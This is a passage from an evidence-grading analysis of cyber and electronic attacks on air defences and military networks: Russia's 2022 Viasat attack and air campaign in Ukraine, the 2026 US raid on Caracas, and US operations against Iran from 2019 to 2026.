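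On 10 May 2022 the United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack. Britain called Russian responsibility "almost certain" in *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*. The American secretary of state said the attack was meant to disrupt "Ukrainian command and control during the invasion" in *Attribution of Russia's Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine* (Blinken, 2022). These are grade 2 claims because the statements did not include the intelligence behind them. The evidence of what the malware did to the modems is grade 1, since researchers have analysed the malware itself.

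### What Ukraine's forces lost

Officials and analysts disagree about how much the loss of the modems hurt Ukraine's army. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in March 2022 that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Reporters assumed he meant military communications. In Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, the journalist Kim Zetter reported that he later told her the satellite link had only been a backup and the army had kept coordinating over land lines.

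Some of Zetter's readers objected that land lines do not reach soldiers at the front. Once Russia had jammed their radios, those soldiers would have needed a satellite link or an insecure mobile phone. But someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told her that it never had enough Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that the mobile networks had stayed up.

Some units certainly lost contact with their commanders. Colonel Leonid Khoda of the 1st Tank Brigade said that military communications were "completely paralyzed". Khoda and other commanders blamed jamming and did not mention Viasat. But Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a Carnegie Endowment study, pointed out that troops in battle may not have distinguished a hacked link from a jammed one. He considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the loss of the modems made the problem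 worse. This seems the most reasonable reading, because Zhora had an interest in making Ukraine look resilient and a backup is most useful when an enemy is jamming the main system.

Khoda's brigade kept fighting despite losing nearly all its communications. Russian forces encircled it near Chernihiv, north-east of Kyiv, in the first days of the war. According to Zabrodskyi and colleagues, its crews surprised Russian units in the forests and did significant damage to them at ranges of 100 to 200 metres. Ukrainian troops did not need new orders to attack the Russian columns driving past them.

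Ukraine replaced the lost links in several ways. Terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, began to arrive four days after the attack. The United States supplied satellite phones and data terminals to officials and to the operators of essential services. Where the jamming worked, some units went back to using runners and dispatch riders, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Electronic Warfare Capabilities Have Had Mixed Results Against Ukraine*.

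### The attack on the air defences

Russia relied on electronic attack and explosives against Ukraine's radars and missile batteries, and there is no public evidence that it hacked them. Bateman found no publicly known case in which Russian hackers had directly disrupted military equipment in the field. He noted that much of Ukraine's equipment was Soviet-designed and presumably had little or no network connection.

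Russia began with an electronic attack. Jammers hid real aircraft and missiles in noise, while unmanned decoys gave radar crews more apparent targets than they could handle. The attack hit the batteries north of Kyiv hardest, which used the long-range S-300 and medium-range Buk, both Soviet anti-aircraft missile systems. Cruise and ballistic missiles followed, then bombers, which mostly dropped unguided bombs from about 12,000 feet on sites Russia had already mapped.

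| When | Ukraine's air defences |
|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Many batteries survive but cannot coordinate |
| First 48 hours | Russia attacks about 75% of fixed sites and about 10% of mobile ones |
| Second and third days | Crews reset jammed radars and move batteries to new positions |
| After the second day | Russia greatly reduces its jamming |
| From 3 March | Missile batteries take over from fighters as the main defence near the front |
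| April | Russian jets largely stop flying beyond the front lines |

The 75 percent figure includes every fixed site that Russia attacked, whether or not the site was destroyed. Bronk and colleagues found that most of the sites Russian aircraft hit held either static radars or the S-125, an outdated missile system. The disruption still helped Russia considerably. Destroying two sites along the Dnipro River opened a gap that let helicopters carry troops to Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, on the first day. In the south, Russia destroyed or suppressed most of the air defences around Kherson and Mykolaiv.

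Zabrodskyi and colleagues also estimate that Ukraine shot down 12 to 18 percent of Russian cruise missiles in the first phase of the war and 40 to 60 percent in the second. They attribute the lower early rate to the scale of the Russian strikes and the confusion those strikes caused. Ukrainian crews may also have improved with practice, in which case the strikes account for only part of the difference.

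For the first few days, Ukraine's fighters had to defend most of the country. Russian jets outnumbered them by as much as 15 to 2 and could fire at them from over 100 kilometres away. When the missile batteries returned, Russian aircraft could no longer fly safely at medium altitude. They flew low instead, where radar-guided missiles have a shorter reach, but this put them within range of thousands of shoulder-fired missiles, which shot down at least eight jets in a week.

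### Why the batteries recovered

Ukraine began to disperse ammunition from its main depots a week before the invasion, and it moved aircraft and air-defence missile systems in the last hours. Russian reconnaissance aircraft had been flying along the border two to four times a day since early February, so Russia knew well where the batteries had been before they moved. This probably explains much of the gap between the 75 percent and the 10 percent.

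Once the war began, Ukraine's air-defense batteries kept moving. Crews could set up one of the newer radars within 15 minutes of stopping. Russia often added a battery's new position to its target list without removing the old one, and many strikes on moving targets came too late. Among the mobile batteries, Russian aircraft seriously damaged only S-300s that had received too little warning or lacked the spare parts to move.

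Buk crews also learned to fight without the rest of their battery. A Buk launch vehicle carries its own radar, so a crew can switch it on, fire and drive away. A crew operating alone loses the wider view that the battery's search radar provides, but it depends less on the links that Russia was jamming. Bronk and colleagues consider these lone vehicles the most effective Ukrainian weapon against Russian jets.

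Ukraine also exploited Russia's poor checks on what it had hit. Ukrainian troops reported over the radio that a working site had been destroyed, and Russian pilots then ignored it when planning their missions. At some airfields, the Ukrainians photographed bombed hangars, printed the damage pattern on sheets and parked aircraft underneath them.

Russia was partly responsible for the recovery. A jammer floods a band of frequencies regardless of whose radios are using it, so Russia's jammers also cut off Russian troops. Many units had not exchanged encryption keys, and some radios contained cheap commercial parts that left them with little protection. After two days, the breakdown in communications endangered the invasion more than Ukraine's missiles did, so Russia cut back the jamming. The Ukrainian batteries that had moved then regained much of their effectiveness.

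Outside help mattered more for Ukraine's computer networks than for its radars. US Cyber Command had sent a team to Ukraine in December 2021 to look for intruders and weaknesses. Its commander, General Paul Nakasone, called this "a contributing factor" in blunting Russia's cyber attacks but not the key reason (Demarest, 2022, *Advance work in Ukraine blunted Russian cyber advantage, US says*). In the air war, the most useful foreign help in the first weeks was probably the shoulder-fired missiles that allies had sent before the invasion to add to Ukraine's own.

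Russia's cyber attacks also faded quickly. Microsoft counted data-destroying attacks on 22 Ukrainian organisations in the first week, then about three attacks a week for the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. Bateman concluded that Russia could keep up a militarily meaningful pace for weeks at most, partly because it had used up the malware it had prepared.

### How much was Russia's own fault

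CSIS's *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine* puts poor military planning first among the reasons Russia failed. If that is right, Ukraine's recovery is weaker evidence about what a better attacker could do.

Plenty of evidence points to bad planning. A very small group drew up the invasion plan, which included no alternative if a fast advance failed. Single aircraft flew more than three-quarters of the medium-altitude daylight strikes and did uneven damage, and Russia seldom sent a second strike to destroy what was left. Planners so readily assumed that the opening strikes had worked that aircraft at first flew without their jamming pods. Russia also struck the deepest targets first and worked back towards the front, which gave the most mobile Ukrainian units the most time to get away. A competent air force would have avoided most of these mistakes and might have destroyed many more Ukrainian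 batteries during the first 24 hours, when the batteries could not coordinate.

But Russia's secrecy caused some of these failures. Most Russian units received their orders only about 24 hours before the invasion, because the planners wanted to deceive Ukraine about where the main attack would come. The deception worked, and Russia had a 12-to-1 advantage in troops north of Kyiv. The secrecy also left those troops without proper maps or working communications. Any attacker planning a sudden strike has to choose between telling its own forces enough to carry it out well and keeping the plan secret.

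Ukraine made mistakes too. It expected the main attack in Donbas, in the east, and kept about half of its combat brigades there. Many units elsewhere were still moving to their positions when the invasion began. An attacker more competent than Russia might therefore also face a defender that is better prepared than Ukraine was.

Russia's results after it improved its tactics are the best test of the bad-planning explanation. Its air force began to change its tactics on the fourth day, sending larger groups of aircraft to provoke Ukrainian radars into switching on and then firing missiles that home in on radar signals. From April, in Donbas, it used drones to make the batteries reveal themselves, jammed them, and then directed artillery and missiles at individual vehicles. This worked well enough to push the Buks back from the front, but by late October Russia still could not control the air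 over most of Ukraine. Poor planning at the outset cannot explain a failure that lasted eight months, although by then Russia had lost the advantage of surprise and Ukraine had more foreign weapons.

The invasion is therefore weak evidence of how many batteries a competent attacker could have destroyed in the first two days, but much better evidence that jamming and confusion wear off within days if the weapons survive. To destroy the weapons, Russia had to know where each vehicle was when it struck. The same requirement is the main difficulty in attacking mobile nuclear launchers.

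## The American raid on Caracas, January 2026

In the early hours of 3 January 2026, American special forces flew into Caracas by helicopter, seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife, and took them to a warship. Venezuela had Russian anti-aircraft missiles but shot down none of the more than 150 American aircraft involved. American officials partly credit cyber and electronic attack. The task was much smaller than Russia's in 2022, because the United States had to suppress the defences around only one city, for less than three hours.

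### The night of the raid

The fullest official account comes from General Caine, whose press conference that day is transcribed in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Discusses the Capture of Nicolas Maduro in Venezuela* (2026). President Trump gave the order at 11:46 p.m. Caracas time. The helicopters crossed the sea at 100 feet, and as they neared the coast, the United States "began layering different effects" from Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies. As the helicopters approached the city, other aircraft began attacking the air defences. The helicopters hid behind the mountains, reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. and came under fire that damaged one of them. By 4:29 a.m. they were back over the water.

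Caine's statement puts Cyber Command's part in the raid at grade 2, but he did not explain what the "effects" were. They could have been anything from intercepting Venezuelan messages to shutting down a radar.

The evidence of bombing is much better. *How Did the Internet Respond in Venezuela on 3 January?* (Peirano, Faria and Acosta, 2026) puts the start of the attack at about 1:50 a.m., eleven minutes before the helicopters landed. One target was Cerro El Volcán, a hill where dozens of telecommunications companies have equipment. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* examined satellite pictures of four other sites. The pictures of La Carlota air base confirm that the strikes destroyed a Buk, the type of medium-range missile system that Ukraine used in 2022. Bellingcat, which investigates using public evidence, found that an American missile designed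 to home in on radar signals had killed a woman near the coast. These claims are grade 1.

The raid also included EA-18G Growlers, Navy jets that jam radars and radios. Caine named them, so their presence is grade 2, but he did not say what they jammed. Modern War Institute's *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid* cites reports that local agents had placed jammers in advance. That claim is grade 3 at best, though it is technically plausible, because a small jammer close to a receiver can drown out signals that a more powerful but distant one could not.

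The most specific claims about hacking come from anonymous officials. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s new ‘non-kinetic effects cell’ bolsters Gen. Caine’s goal*, the New York Times reported in late January that cyber weapons had knocked out power, radar and handheld radios. These claims are grade 3. The radio claim is the hardest to assess because ordinary jamming would have had the same effect, and the United States had jamming aircraft overhead.

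President Trump also said that month that a secret weapon, which he called the "discombobulator", had disrupted Venezuela's defences (Sullivan, 2026, *Trump says U.S. used ‘discombobulator’ weapon in Maduro raid*). This is grade 2, but he did not describe how the weapon worked, so the claim adds almost nothing to what Caine had already said.

### What cut the power

Trump said that "a certain expertise" had largely turned off the lights of Caracas, and many reports took this to mean hacking. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) stated that the blackout "was not the result of bombed transmission towers or severed power lines", although videos of wrecked substations had by then been public for more than two weeks.

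The blackout was also smaller than Trump's words suggest. Security Affairs' *What is happening to the Internet in Venezuela?* reported that NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, found that connections had dropped in parts of Caracas where the power was out. But Peirano and colleagues found that only one of 42 measuring devices hosted by volunteers on Venezuelan networks had lost its connection, and only briefly. Devices with backup batteries would have stayed online, so this count may understate the outage. Internet data can show roughly where the power failed but not whether hacking or gunfire caused it, because a router goes offline the same way in either case.

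Former officials and security experts argued in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) that a cyber attack caused the blackout. The lights went out at once, without flickering, and only areas near the operation lost power. Several substations had power back within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, argued that if the Americans had bombed the equipment, "it wouldn't come back on right away". The anonymous officials said that the hackers could restore the power as well as cut it, and that most residents had it back within minutes, according to SecurityWeek.

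The physical evidence suggests that damage to substations caused the outages, rather than a cyber attack. Corpoelec, the state power company, announced on 4 January that the attack had severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and put four power lines out of service. Airwars (2026), which records harm to civilians in war, lists exact locations for both substations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet marks, blown doors and leaking oil, and reports damage to a third substation at Fuerte Tiuna, the military complex where Maduro was staying. The experts who reviewed the footage agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages. One of them, Patrick Miller, saw no need for a cyber attack if the Americans were going to shoot up the substations anyway.

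CSIS seems to contradict this by saying that the United States did not strike electrical targets. But it was contrasting the raid with the attempts to cut power to all of Iraq in 1991 and 2003, and its satellite analysis did not cover Panamericana or Escuela Militar. Bullet holes in a control-room wall would also be hard to see in satellite images, so the videos from the ground are better evidence here.

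Corpoelec's statement helps narrow the dispute. Venezuela's energy ministry said Panamericana supplied circuits including Prado de María, Coche and Escuela Militar. On 4 January, Prado de María and parts of Coche still had no power, and crews were working to restore Escuela Militar. So gunfire or explosives very probably caused the long outages, which, according to SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, lasted up to three days in some neighbourhoods.

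The signs of hacking that Axios listed are weaker evidence than they seem. When a bullet damages a transformer, automatic breakers cut the circuit in a fraction of a second, so the lights also go out without flickering. A damaged substation darkens only the districts it serves, and operators can often reconnect some of them through other lines. Physical damage would be a harder explanation to defend if many districts regained power within minutes, but the evidence that they did comes mainly from the anonymous officials. Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan engineer whose team was in the country, told CyberScoop that very few areas had such a short outage.

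RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* suggests graphite bombs as another possible cause of the blackout. These scatter conductive fibres that short-circuit electrical equipment. They could have caused sudden local outages with little lasting damage, but RUSI cites no physical evidence that the United States used them. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that spies or Venezuelan accomplices could have flipped the switches by hand.

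Records from the grid could settle most of this:

| Evidence | If hackers cut the power | If physical damage cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaker records | Breakers opened on command, with no electrical fault first | Breakers opened automatically after a fault |
| Timing | Lights went out before anyone fired on the substations | Lights went out as the shots landed, or afterwards |
| Districts affected | Some had no connection to a damaged substation | All depended on damaged equipment |
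| Return of power | Operators switched it back on without repairs | Crews had to repair equipment or reroute power |
| Control computers | Unexplained logins, malicious code or deleted records | Nothing unusual before the damage |

Finding a command to open a breaker would not by itself prove a cyber attack, because an insider could have sent it. Investigators would also need to trace where the command came from. An expert at the security company Dragos told Axios that Corpoelec might not have the data to do this. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyber attack on the grid when CyberScoop published its account.

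Both explanations may be correct. Earl Shockley, who worked on power grids for forty years, suggested to CyberScoop that hackers could have cut the power first and that gunfire then kept Venezuela from restoring it quickly. This would fit both the officials' account and the damage, though hacking isn't needed to explain the damage. The cyber attack on the grid therefore remains a plausible grade 3 claim, and the damage to the substations is grade 1.

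The blackout may not have mattered much to the air defences. Armed forces usually plan for power cuts, as Takshashila Institution's *Chasing the Cyber Enigma in Venezuela* (2026) points out, though outsiders don't know how well Venezuela had prepared. The Americans seem to have taken Venezuela's backup power seriously, since CSIS's pictures show that they destroyed a building at Fuerte Tiuna that probably held emergency generators for the nearby bunkers.

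### Defences that were hardly working

Venezuela's most powerful anti-aircraft weapon was the long-range S-300. A New York Times investigation, republished in Deccan Herald as *Russia's fearsome arsenal fizzled in Venezuela*, quotes American officials as saying that neither the S-300s nor the Buks were connected to radar when the helicopters arrived. Four current and former officials said that Venezuela had been unable to maintain the systems and often lacked spare parts and trained people. The systems may not have worked for years.

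These officials are anonymous, so their claims are grade 3, but some of the physical evidence supports them. Videos from Catia La Mar, on the coast, show bombed warehouses containing Buk launchers and a command vehicle that Venezuela had apparently never deployed. CSIS found other launchers parked in the open without camouflage.

Ukraine's lone Buk vehicles had shown that a disconnected launcher can still be useful, but their crews kept moving. Venezuela left its launchers in warehouses and on airfields, where American planners could find them.

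The state of the radars is less clear. *Eight Military Takeaways from the Maduro Raid* notes that the Chinese JY-27A, which its makers say can detect stealth aircraft 150 miles away, did not perform as advertised. But Yaser Trujillo, a military analyst in Venezuela, told the New York Times that the detection radar "was not activated, deployed or operational". If so, the raid did not test the JY-27A. Marins, by contrast, lists three Chinese radar types and one Russian type as operational until very recently in *How strong is the Venezuelan military?*. Even a working radar is of little use if it can't pass its data to the missile crews, and CSIS's *The Geopolitics of Maduro’s Capture* suggests that Venezuela may have had trouble linking its Chinese radars to its Russian missiles.

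This makes the claims about jamming and hacking harder to evaluate. An analyst quoted in Army Technology's *Why did Venezuela's air defence fail in US Caracas raid?* says that jamming forced the S-300's radar operators to increase their power, which revealed their positions to American missiles. That could not have happened if the S-300s had no working radar. The officials who said that hackers disabled Venezuela's radars may be right, but if the radars were not connected to the launchers, disabling them would have done more to delay warning of the raid than to prevent missile launches.

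Venezuela also had plenty of warning that an attack might come. Maduro asked Russia for more radars and air-defence systems in October 2025. Trump (2026), in *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela*, claimed that the defenders "knew we were coming" and were in a "ready position", while Caine said the helicopters kept "totally the element of surprise". The missiles in the warehouses fit Caine's account better than Trump's. Perhaps the Venezuelans expected an attack sometime but not that night.

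### Months of American preparation

The United States had months to study Venezuela's defences while they decayed. Caine described months of planning and rehearsal, during which intelligence agencies learned where Maduro slept and what he ate. The force was ready in early December and waited about four weeks for good weather and other conditions. If hackers had already broken into Venezuelan networks, they had to stay hidden during that wait.

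Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop that the campaign probably took months to find cyber targets, days to prepare the physical ones, and a single night to carry out. The hackers would have needed to learn what each system did and which software it ran. According to Lawfare, American agencies had earlier experience, since the CIA had once disrupted the Venezuelan military's payroll system, and American cyber power is far greater than Venezuela's.

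Electronic attack needed preparation as well. Russia had used S-300s in Syria and Ukraine, so Western forces had spent years recording how the systems' radars and radios behaved. Tom Withington, a specialist in electronic warfare, told Army Technology that this work made it possible to develop ways to jam them.

Brigadier General Ryan Messer told senators that the Joint Staff had spent six months building a "nonkinetic effects cell" to include cyber and electronic attack in its plans from the start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects at the Forefront*. Opening remarks at an April hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described the raid as one of three recent operations that used cyber attack in this way. The other two were against Iran.

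### What a working defence would have changed

The raid is good evidence that the United States can combine jamming, bombing and probably hacking on a tight schedule. It is much weaker evidence of how well the jamming and hacking would work against a country that maintains its equipment and trains its crews, because if a radar was already broken, nobody can tell whether the attack would have disabled it.

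Withington considers older S-300s "as good as dead metal" against air power like that of the United States, but warns against assuming the same of the newer S-400. Russia has designed the S-400 to resist jamming by changing frequency more quickly and processing signals digitally. Western forces have been studying it in Ukraine and so know something about it, but the Caracas raid did not test it.

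Geography also made the Americans' task easier. CSIS found that they attacked only the defences along the helicopters' route and left many others alone. Mountains around Caracas may have hidden the low-flying helicopters from radars outside the city. An attacker who wanted to destroy missiles spread across a large country would have to open many such routes or disable the whole air-defence network, possibly for days.

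Hacking and radar jamming would also have done little against Venezuela's shoulder-fired missiles, which need neither radar nor the electricity grid. Maduro had boasted of having at least 5,000 of them. Videos of the raid show what appears to be a single launch. American aircraft responded with heavy fire, which two officials told the New York Times may have discouraged other soldiers from firing their missiles. Ukrainian soldiers had used such missiles much more effectively against low-flying Russian jets.

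## American attacks on Iranian military systems, 2019 to 2026

The United States attacked Iranian military computers in 2019, 2025 and 2026, and its officials said more in public each time. In 2026, General Caine said that cyber and space attacks had left Iran unable to respond effectively. His claim can be checked against events because Iran, unlike Venezuela, fired back on a large scale, and several governments and research groups counted what it fired.

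### June 2019: launch computers or a shipping database

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off the air strikes he had considered in return, but let a cyber attack go ahead that night. Two days later, *Trump approved cyber-strikes against Iran's missile systems* (Nakashima, 2019), in the Washington Post, reported that Cyber Command had disabled the computers that Iran's Revolutionary Guard used to control rocket and missile launches. Nakashima's anonymous sources said the attack had taken weeks, if not months, to prepare. *AP Sources* (Abdollah, 2019) named the same target but described the effect as temporary.

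The first reports named different targets. Kannan (2019), in *What Really Happened in the Cyber Command Action Against Iran?*, compared them and concluded that they probably described three separate operations: one against missile launch controls, one against an intelligence group that tracked oil tankers, and one against the communications of Kata'ib Hezbollah, an Iranian-backed militia. He also repeated the New York Times's point that the only way to learn whether the attack on launch controls had worked would be for Iran to try to fire a missile and fail. Nobody has reported such a failure. Iran's telecommunications minister wrote that "No successful attack has been carried out by them", according to SecurityWeek's *Iran Denies Being Hit by US Cyber Attack*. Experts told AFP that the American claim would be almost impossible to substantiate (*US cyber attack on Iran shrouded in digital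 'fog of war'*, 2019).

In late August senior American officials gave a different account in a New York Times article. They said the attack had wiped a database the Revolutionary Guard used to choose which tankers to attack, and had taken some of its military communications networks offline. They had expected the effects to be temporary, but more than two months later Iran had not recovered the data and was still repairing the networks. A senior defence official also said air-defence and missile systems had not been targets, and that the earlier reports were inaccurate. Chesney (2019), in *A Cyber Command Operational Update*, took this as a powerful reminder to be cautious about such stories.

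Both versions are grade 3, and no outsider has examined any code or damaged equipment. Both sets of sources also had motives for what they said. In June the government had just cancelled an air strike and may have wanted to appear to have hit something important. In August the officials were partly trying to convince colleagues that the operation had been worthwhile, and denying an attack on missile systems could also have protected any access the United States still had to them. The database is the better-supported target because it fits reports from both months. The report of an attack on launch computers may have come from someone who heard that the Guard's military networks were down and assumed that this included missile control, but that is a guess.

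Lewis and Unal published their commentary in July, between the two accounts of the operation, and treated the attack on weapons systems as fact. If the August denial is right, the 2019 operation destroyed Iranian records and disrupted Iranian communications, and there is no good public example of a cyber attack that stopped a launch computer.

Unlike bombing, the operation also reduced American access to intelligence. The United States had been collecting intelligence from the Guard's network before the attack, and Gary Brown, a former legal counsel for Cyber Command, said that access "is burned when you go into the system and delete something". Chesney points out that the Americans may have had other ways in, so they may not have lost all their access. As for the benefit, officials said there had been no significant covert attacks on tankers since June. But Iran openly seized a British tanker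 in that time, and it may have had other reasons to stop the covert attacks.

### June 2025: one device in the chain

On 22 June 2025 American bombers attacked the nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, all within half an hour. Caine publicly thanked Cyber Command for its support but did not explain what it had done. The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (2026) cites several anonymous officials, who said that American operators had attacked a separate military system connected to the three sites, which helped prevent Iran from firing anti-aircraft missiles at the bombers. The operators hit an "aim point", the military's term for a mapped node on a network, such as a router, server or peripheral device. The officials would not say which kind of device it was.

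One device can matter this much because an air defence works as a chain. A radar has to detect the aircraft, a data link has to send its position to a command post, an officer there has to assign the target, and a launcher has to receive the order and carry it out. If each step depends on the one before, disabling any of them prevents the shot, so the attacker can target the least protected one.

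Some invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose that 20 devices are all essential and that an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any given one, independently of the others. The chance of breaking into at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Now suppose that every device has an independent backup, so that the attacker has to break into both members of at least one pair. The chance falls to

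1 − (1 − 0.1²)²⁰ ≈ 18%.

The backups help much less if they share a flaw, as two routers of the same model might. A defender can also shorten the chain, as Ukraine's lone Buk crews did.

The officials contrasted this with breaking into a military system inside one of the fortified sites. One of them said going "upstream" can be "extraordinarily hard", especially against Iran, China, Russia or North Korea. "Upstream" presumably means working inwards from the edge of a network to the protected systems. The official did not give reasons, but some are fairly obvious. Computers inside a mountain have few outside connections, and Iran had known since Stuxnet that people could carry malware onto isolated computers. An attacker also needs a custom payload for specialised military equipment. A router, by contrast, has to exchange data with other machines to do its job, and if it is a commercial model,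 the attacker can buy one to practise on.

Attacking indirectly still requires a lot of intelligence. Before attacking a router, planners have to know that the missile crews depend on it and have no other path for their data. The NSA supplied that intelligence in this case.

Cyber Command's involvement is grade 2, based on Caine's statement, and the attack on a single device is grade 3. How much the cyber attack contributed is unknown, because the bombers had plenty of other protection. They were B-2s, which are designed to be hard for radar to detect, and Israel had been bombing Iran, including its air defences, since 13 June. Space Force electronic warfare units also helped to protect them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*. The cyber attack may have stopped missiles that Iran would otherwise have fired, or the Iranian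 crews might not have detected the bombers even without it.

### February 2026: the "first movers"

The third operation opened a much bigger war. At 9:45 a.m. Tehran time on 28 February 2026, more than 100 American aircraft attacked Iran together with Israel's air force. At a briefing two days later, Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had been the "first movers" and that their operations had disrupted communications and sensor networks, "leaving the adversary without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively" (U.S. Department of War, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*).

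Matishak's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says* called Caine's statement the most public acknowledgement yet of Cyber Command's part in a major operation. Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) noted that it lacked detail. Caine did not name a network, describe a method or say how long any disruption lasted. The claim is grade 2, and outsiders have to work out for themselves how much of Iran's silence was due to hacking.

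Bombs account for much of the disruption to Iranian military systems. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel more than 750, according to Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, an analysis for CSIS. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the American headquarters for the Middle East, lists command centres and air-defence systems among the types of target its forces had bombed by 28 March. As in Ukraine, it is hard to tell whether hacking, jamming or bombing silenced a radio. Any effect of hacking alone would have been easiest to see in the minutes before the first bombs landed, but nobody has published evidence about those minutes.

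Some of the rest was probably jamming. The Space Force has ground-based jammers that can interfere with satellite links, and Charles Galbreath, a space operations specialist at the Mitchell Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would expect the United States to have blocked Iran's satellite communications. That would be electronic attack, although Caine mentioned it alongside cyber operations. Officials declined to identify the systems they had used.

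CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?* reports that internet connectivity in Iran fell to about 4 percent of normal. It attributes most of the fall to the Iranian government rather than to a cyber attack; the government had already restricted the internet in January during protests. Strikes may also have damaged fibre-optic cables. A government might cut its own connections to keep foreign hackers out as well as to keep its citizens quiet, so the blackout may have made Cyber Command's work harder. The blackout does not show whether military networks were disrupted, since these can keep running without the public internet.

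The cyber attacks that outsiders could see for themselves had little to do with weapons. Someone, reportedly Israel, took over a prayer-times app with more than five million downloads and used it to urge Iranians to defect. Hackers also put anti-government messages on Iranian news sites.

A much smaller operation was more useful to the military. RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* reports that the attackers disrupted mobile phone towers near Khamenei's compound so that his guards would not receive a warning. It does not specify whether they used software or jamming. The CIA had learned from a human source where Khamenei would be, and Israel already had access to Iranian traffic cameras. The towers only had to fail briefly, in one neighbourhood, while the planes were on their way. According to RUSI's commentary, cyber capabilities are almost certainly critical for gathering intelligence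 before such an operation, but not decisive on their own.

Caine's claim holds up best for Iran's air defences. He reported that the attackers had achieved local air superiority within 57 hours. The United States had lost three F-15Es by then, none to enemy fire. Park found that, between the seventh and tenth days, American aircraft could fly over large parts of Iran with few limitations and had switched from missiles costing about $3.5 million each to bombs costing less than $100,000. Hacking and jamming may well have helped at the start, but by the time American aircraft could fly this freely, they and Israeli aircraft had been bombing for a week.

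### Iran's response

Iran began firing ballistic missiles on the first day. In his briefing, Caine praised American and allied crews for intercepting hundreds of them. At the same event, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that four Americans had died and that a weapon had got through the defences and hit an operations centre. The claim that Iran could not "respond effectively" therefore depends heavily on what "effectively" means.

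Israel's opening attack in June 2025 seems to have paralysed Iran's missile forces for longer than the 2026 campaign did, even though American officials described the 2026 campaign as starting with cyber and space attacks. According to *Iran’s Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, a March 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank JINSA, Iran fired no missiles for eighteen hours after the Israeli attack, responding at first only with drones. In 2026 it fired missile barrages on the opening day. Iran had more reason to be ready in 2026, because the United States had spent 30 days visibly moving ships and aircraft into the region.

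Counts of Iran's launches in the first days vary. Park puts the total at more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles by 3 March. Gulf News' *Iran's barrage was supposed to wreak havoc in Mideast* (2026) reports 1,745 drones, 735 ballistic missiles and 25 cruise missiles by 4 March. A table in The Jerusalem Post (2026) lists 480 ballistic missiles on the first day and 2,000 in five days. The five-day figure is hard to believe, because Iran was still firing weeks later and the same article estimates that it started with 2,500.

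By all these accounts, the launch rate then fell steeply. On 4 March Caine said that missile launches were down 86 percent from the first day and drone launches 73 percent. A day later Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, put the falls at 90 and 83 percent, according to The Times of Israel's *Iranian ballistic missile attacks down 90% since start of war* (2026). Officials had an interest in reporting large falls, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that independent data from ACLED, a group that tracks conflicts, also showed a slowdown.

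Iran's fire was heavy at the start and fell as the bombing continued, which counts against the idea that hacking and jamming kept Iran from responding. RUSI's commentary notes that in Ukraine and Venezuela cyber effects mattered most at the start of a campaign. If they had held Iran back, its fire should have been weakest in the first hours and recovered as crews found other ways to communicate. Park attributes the decline mainly to strikes on launchers, missile stocks and factories, and says the loss of leaders may have contributed to the early drop. Iran may also have been saving its remaining weapons. Without the cyber and space attacks, Iran might have fired far more on the first day, but nobody has offered evidence of that.

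Iran could fire missiles with little help from its sensors because most of its targets did not move, and a crew that already has the coordinates of an American base does not need radar to aim at it. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that American plans had underestimated "the depth of Iran’s pre-positioned targeting intelligence on fixed U.S. infrastructure". The Washington Post had also reported that Russia gave Iran intelligence for targeting American forces, a source that disabling Iran's own sensors would not cut off.

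### Damage to American radars and bases

*Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post investigation published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. Most of the satellite pictures came from Iranian state-affiliated media, because American companies had agreed to hold theirs back. The reporters checked 109 of them against European and other images, found no sign of manipulation, and left out 19 that they could not confirm. The damage is therefore grade 1. The count is partial, because the pictures run only to 14 April and do not cover everything.

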